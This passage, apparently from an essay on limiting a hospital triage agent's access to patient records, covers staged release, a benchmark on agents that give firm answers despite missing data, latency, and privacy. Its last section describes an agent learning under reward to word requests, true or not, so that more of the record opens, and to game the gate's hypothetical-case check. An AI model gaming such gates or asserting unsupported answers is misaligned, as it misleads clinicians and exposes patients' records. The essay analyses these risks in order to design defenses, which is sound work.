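| Has she had a blood clot? | Yes, from 3 to 2 | Search of the notes | Yes, a lung clot seven years ago |
| Has she had panic attacks? | No, under the hospital's rules | None | Counselling notes stay closed |

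The agent proposes level 2 without learning about the termination. This is possible because the hospital chose to treat a missing code as an unanswered question instead of a "no", and not to let a history of panic attacks lower a breathless patient's urgency.

The search of the notes is the weak point. A separate program has to find the right sentence in the discharge letter and reduce it to one fact. It might mistake "no sign of a clot" for a clot, or record her mother's clot as hers. The log should link to the letter so that a nurse or doctor who doubts the answer can check it.

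### Whether agents notice that data is missing

Staged release fails if the agent doesn't detect that it lacks information. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 cases from real, de-identified hospital records. In each case, an agent investigated a question about past care, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that data was missing or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

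All 16 systems answered too readily. They gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the record didn't justify one, but held back in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where it settled the question. Only 46% to 67% of their reports of missing data were correct.

In staged release, an agent that answers too readily would stop before opening the letter, while one that wrongly reports missing data would open records it didn't need. The rates may differ in triage, because the benchmark's agents could search the patient's whole chart, and Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many cases with missing evidence. But every system erred more often by answering too readily, so a hospital should expect its agent to stop too early more often than it asks for too much.

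A system can recognise a gap in the record and still give a firm answer. In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen, which can be a sign of a dangerous infection. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the record couldn't establish what had caused the confusion. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer anyway. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the missing test but still answered "no". In staged release, software could prevent this kind of error by rejecting a final level while a question that could change it is still open.

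Asking the agent to try again would probably not help much. In a shorter article on the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that the systems they reran mostly repeated their wrong answers. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A better remedy is to take the questions for common complaints from a guideline. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a telephone triage system that works this way. A language model answers one guideline question at a time from the nurse's notes, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation. The model reads all the notes, so the system doesn't limit access. But a hospital could combine this structure with staged release. The agent would then have to ask every breathless patient about earlier clots, though it could still add its own questions.

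### Four objections

In emergency care, the software for these checks adds little delay. ToolMinimize's rule-based version delayed a typical call by 1.77 milliseconds, and its optional language-model check took about 800 milliseconds. Ten language-model checks would take about eight seconds, compared with a median of 40 seconds for a whole Scout task at Duke. Calls still need a time limit, because 1% of ToolMinimize's calls took at least 10.8 seconds before Li and Xu set one. Waiting for a person to approve a release would take much longer, so the agent should propose the more urgent level in the meantime. A patient who has stopped breathing needs immediate treatment, without waiting for an agent.

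A harder objection to answer is that some facts matter although nobody would think to ask about them. An old anaesthetic record might mention a rare heart condition that explains Ms Brandt's breathlessness, and no standard list of questions would include it. The hospital can look for such cases afterwards by taking a random sample of visits, comparing the agent's level with the one reviewers would choose after reading the whole record, and adding a question about any decisive fact they find. If reviewers found no missed fact in 3,000 visits, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. But people or software would have to read 3,000 full records, which is a considerable intrusion, and the audit would still miss some rare facts. Full access wouldn't guarantee that the agent noticed them either, since every model in the obstetric study did worse with the full history than with the relevant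 evidence alone.

AirGapAgent and the program that searches Ms Brandt's notes both have to read everything to decide what to withhold. Privacy Conductor's gate reads only labels, but someone has to read each document once to label it. The hospital can make the exposure much smaller by running the search program on its own machines, having it keep no copy of the text and return only short answers, and never giving the notes to the agent that talks to users and outside services. Under HIPAA, the search is probably still a use of her record, so the hospital would have to justify it.

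Finally, an agent might learn to justify any request. If developers reward it for accurate triage, and certain phrases open more of the record, training could favour those phrases whether or not they are true. Privacy Conductor's gate avoids this problem because its decisions don't depend on how a request is worded, but they don't depend on the task either. A gate for staged release could test the agent's claim without opening any of the record, by giving the agent two hypothetical versions of the case, one with "previous clot: yes" and one with "previous clot: no". If both produced the same triage level, the answer couldn't matter and the gate would refuse the request. An agent that sets the level by its own judgement might still learn to respond to these hypothetical cases in whatever way opens the record. A fixed rule for turning answers into levels would prevent that, but the hospital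 would lose whatever the agent's judgement adds.
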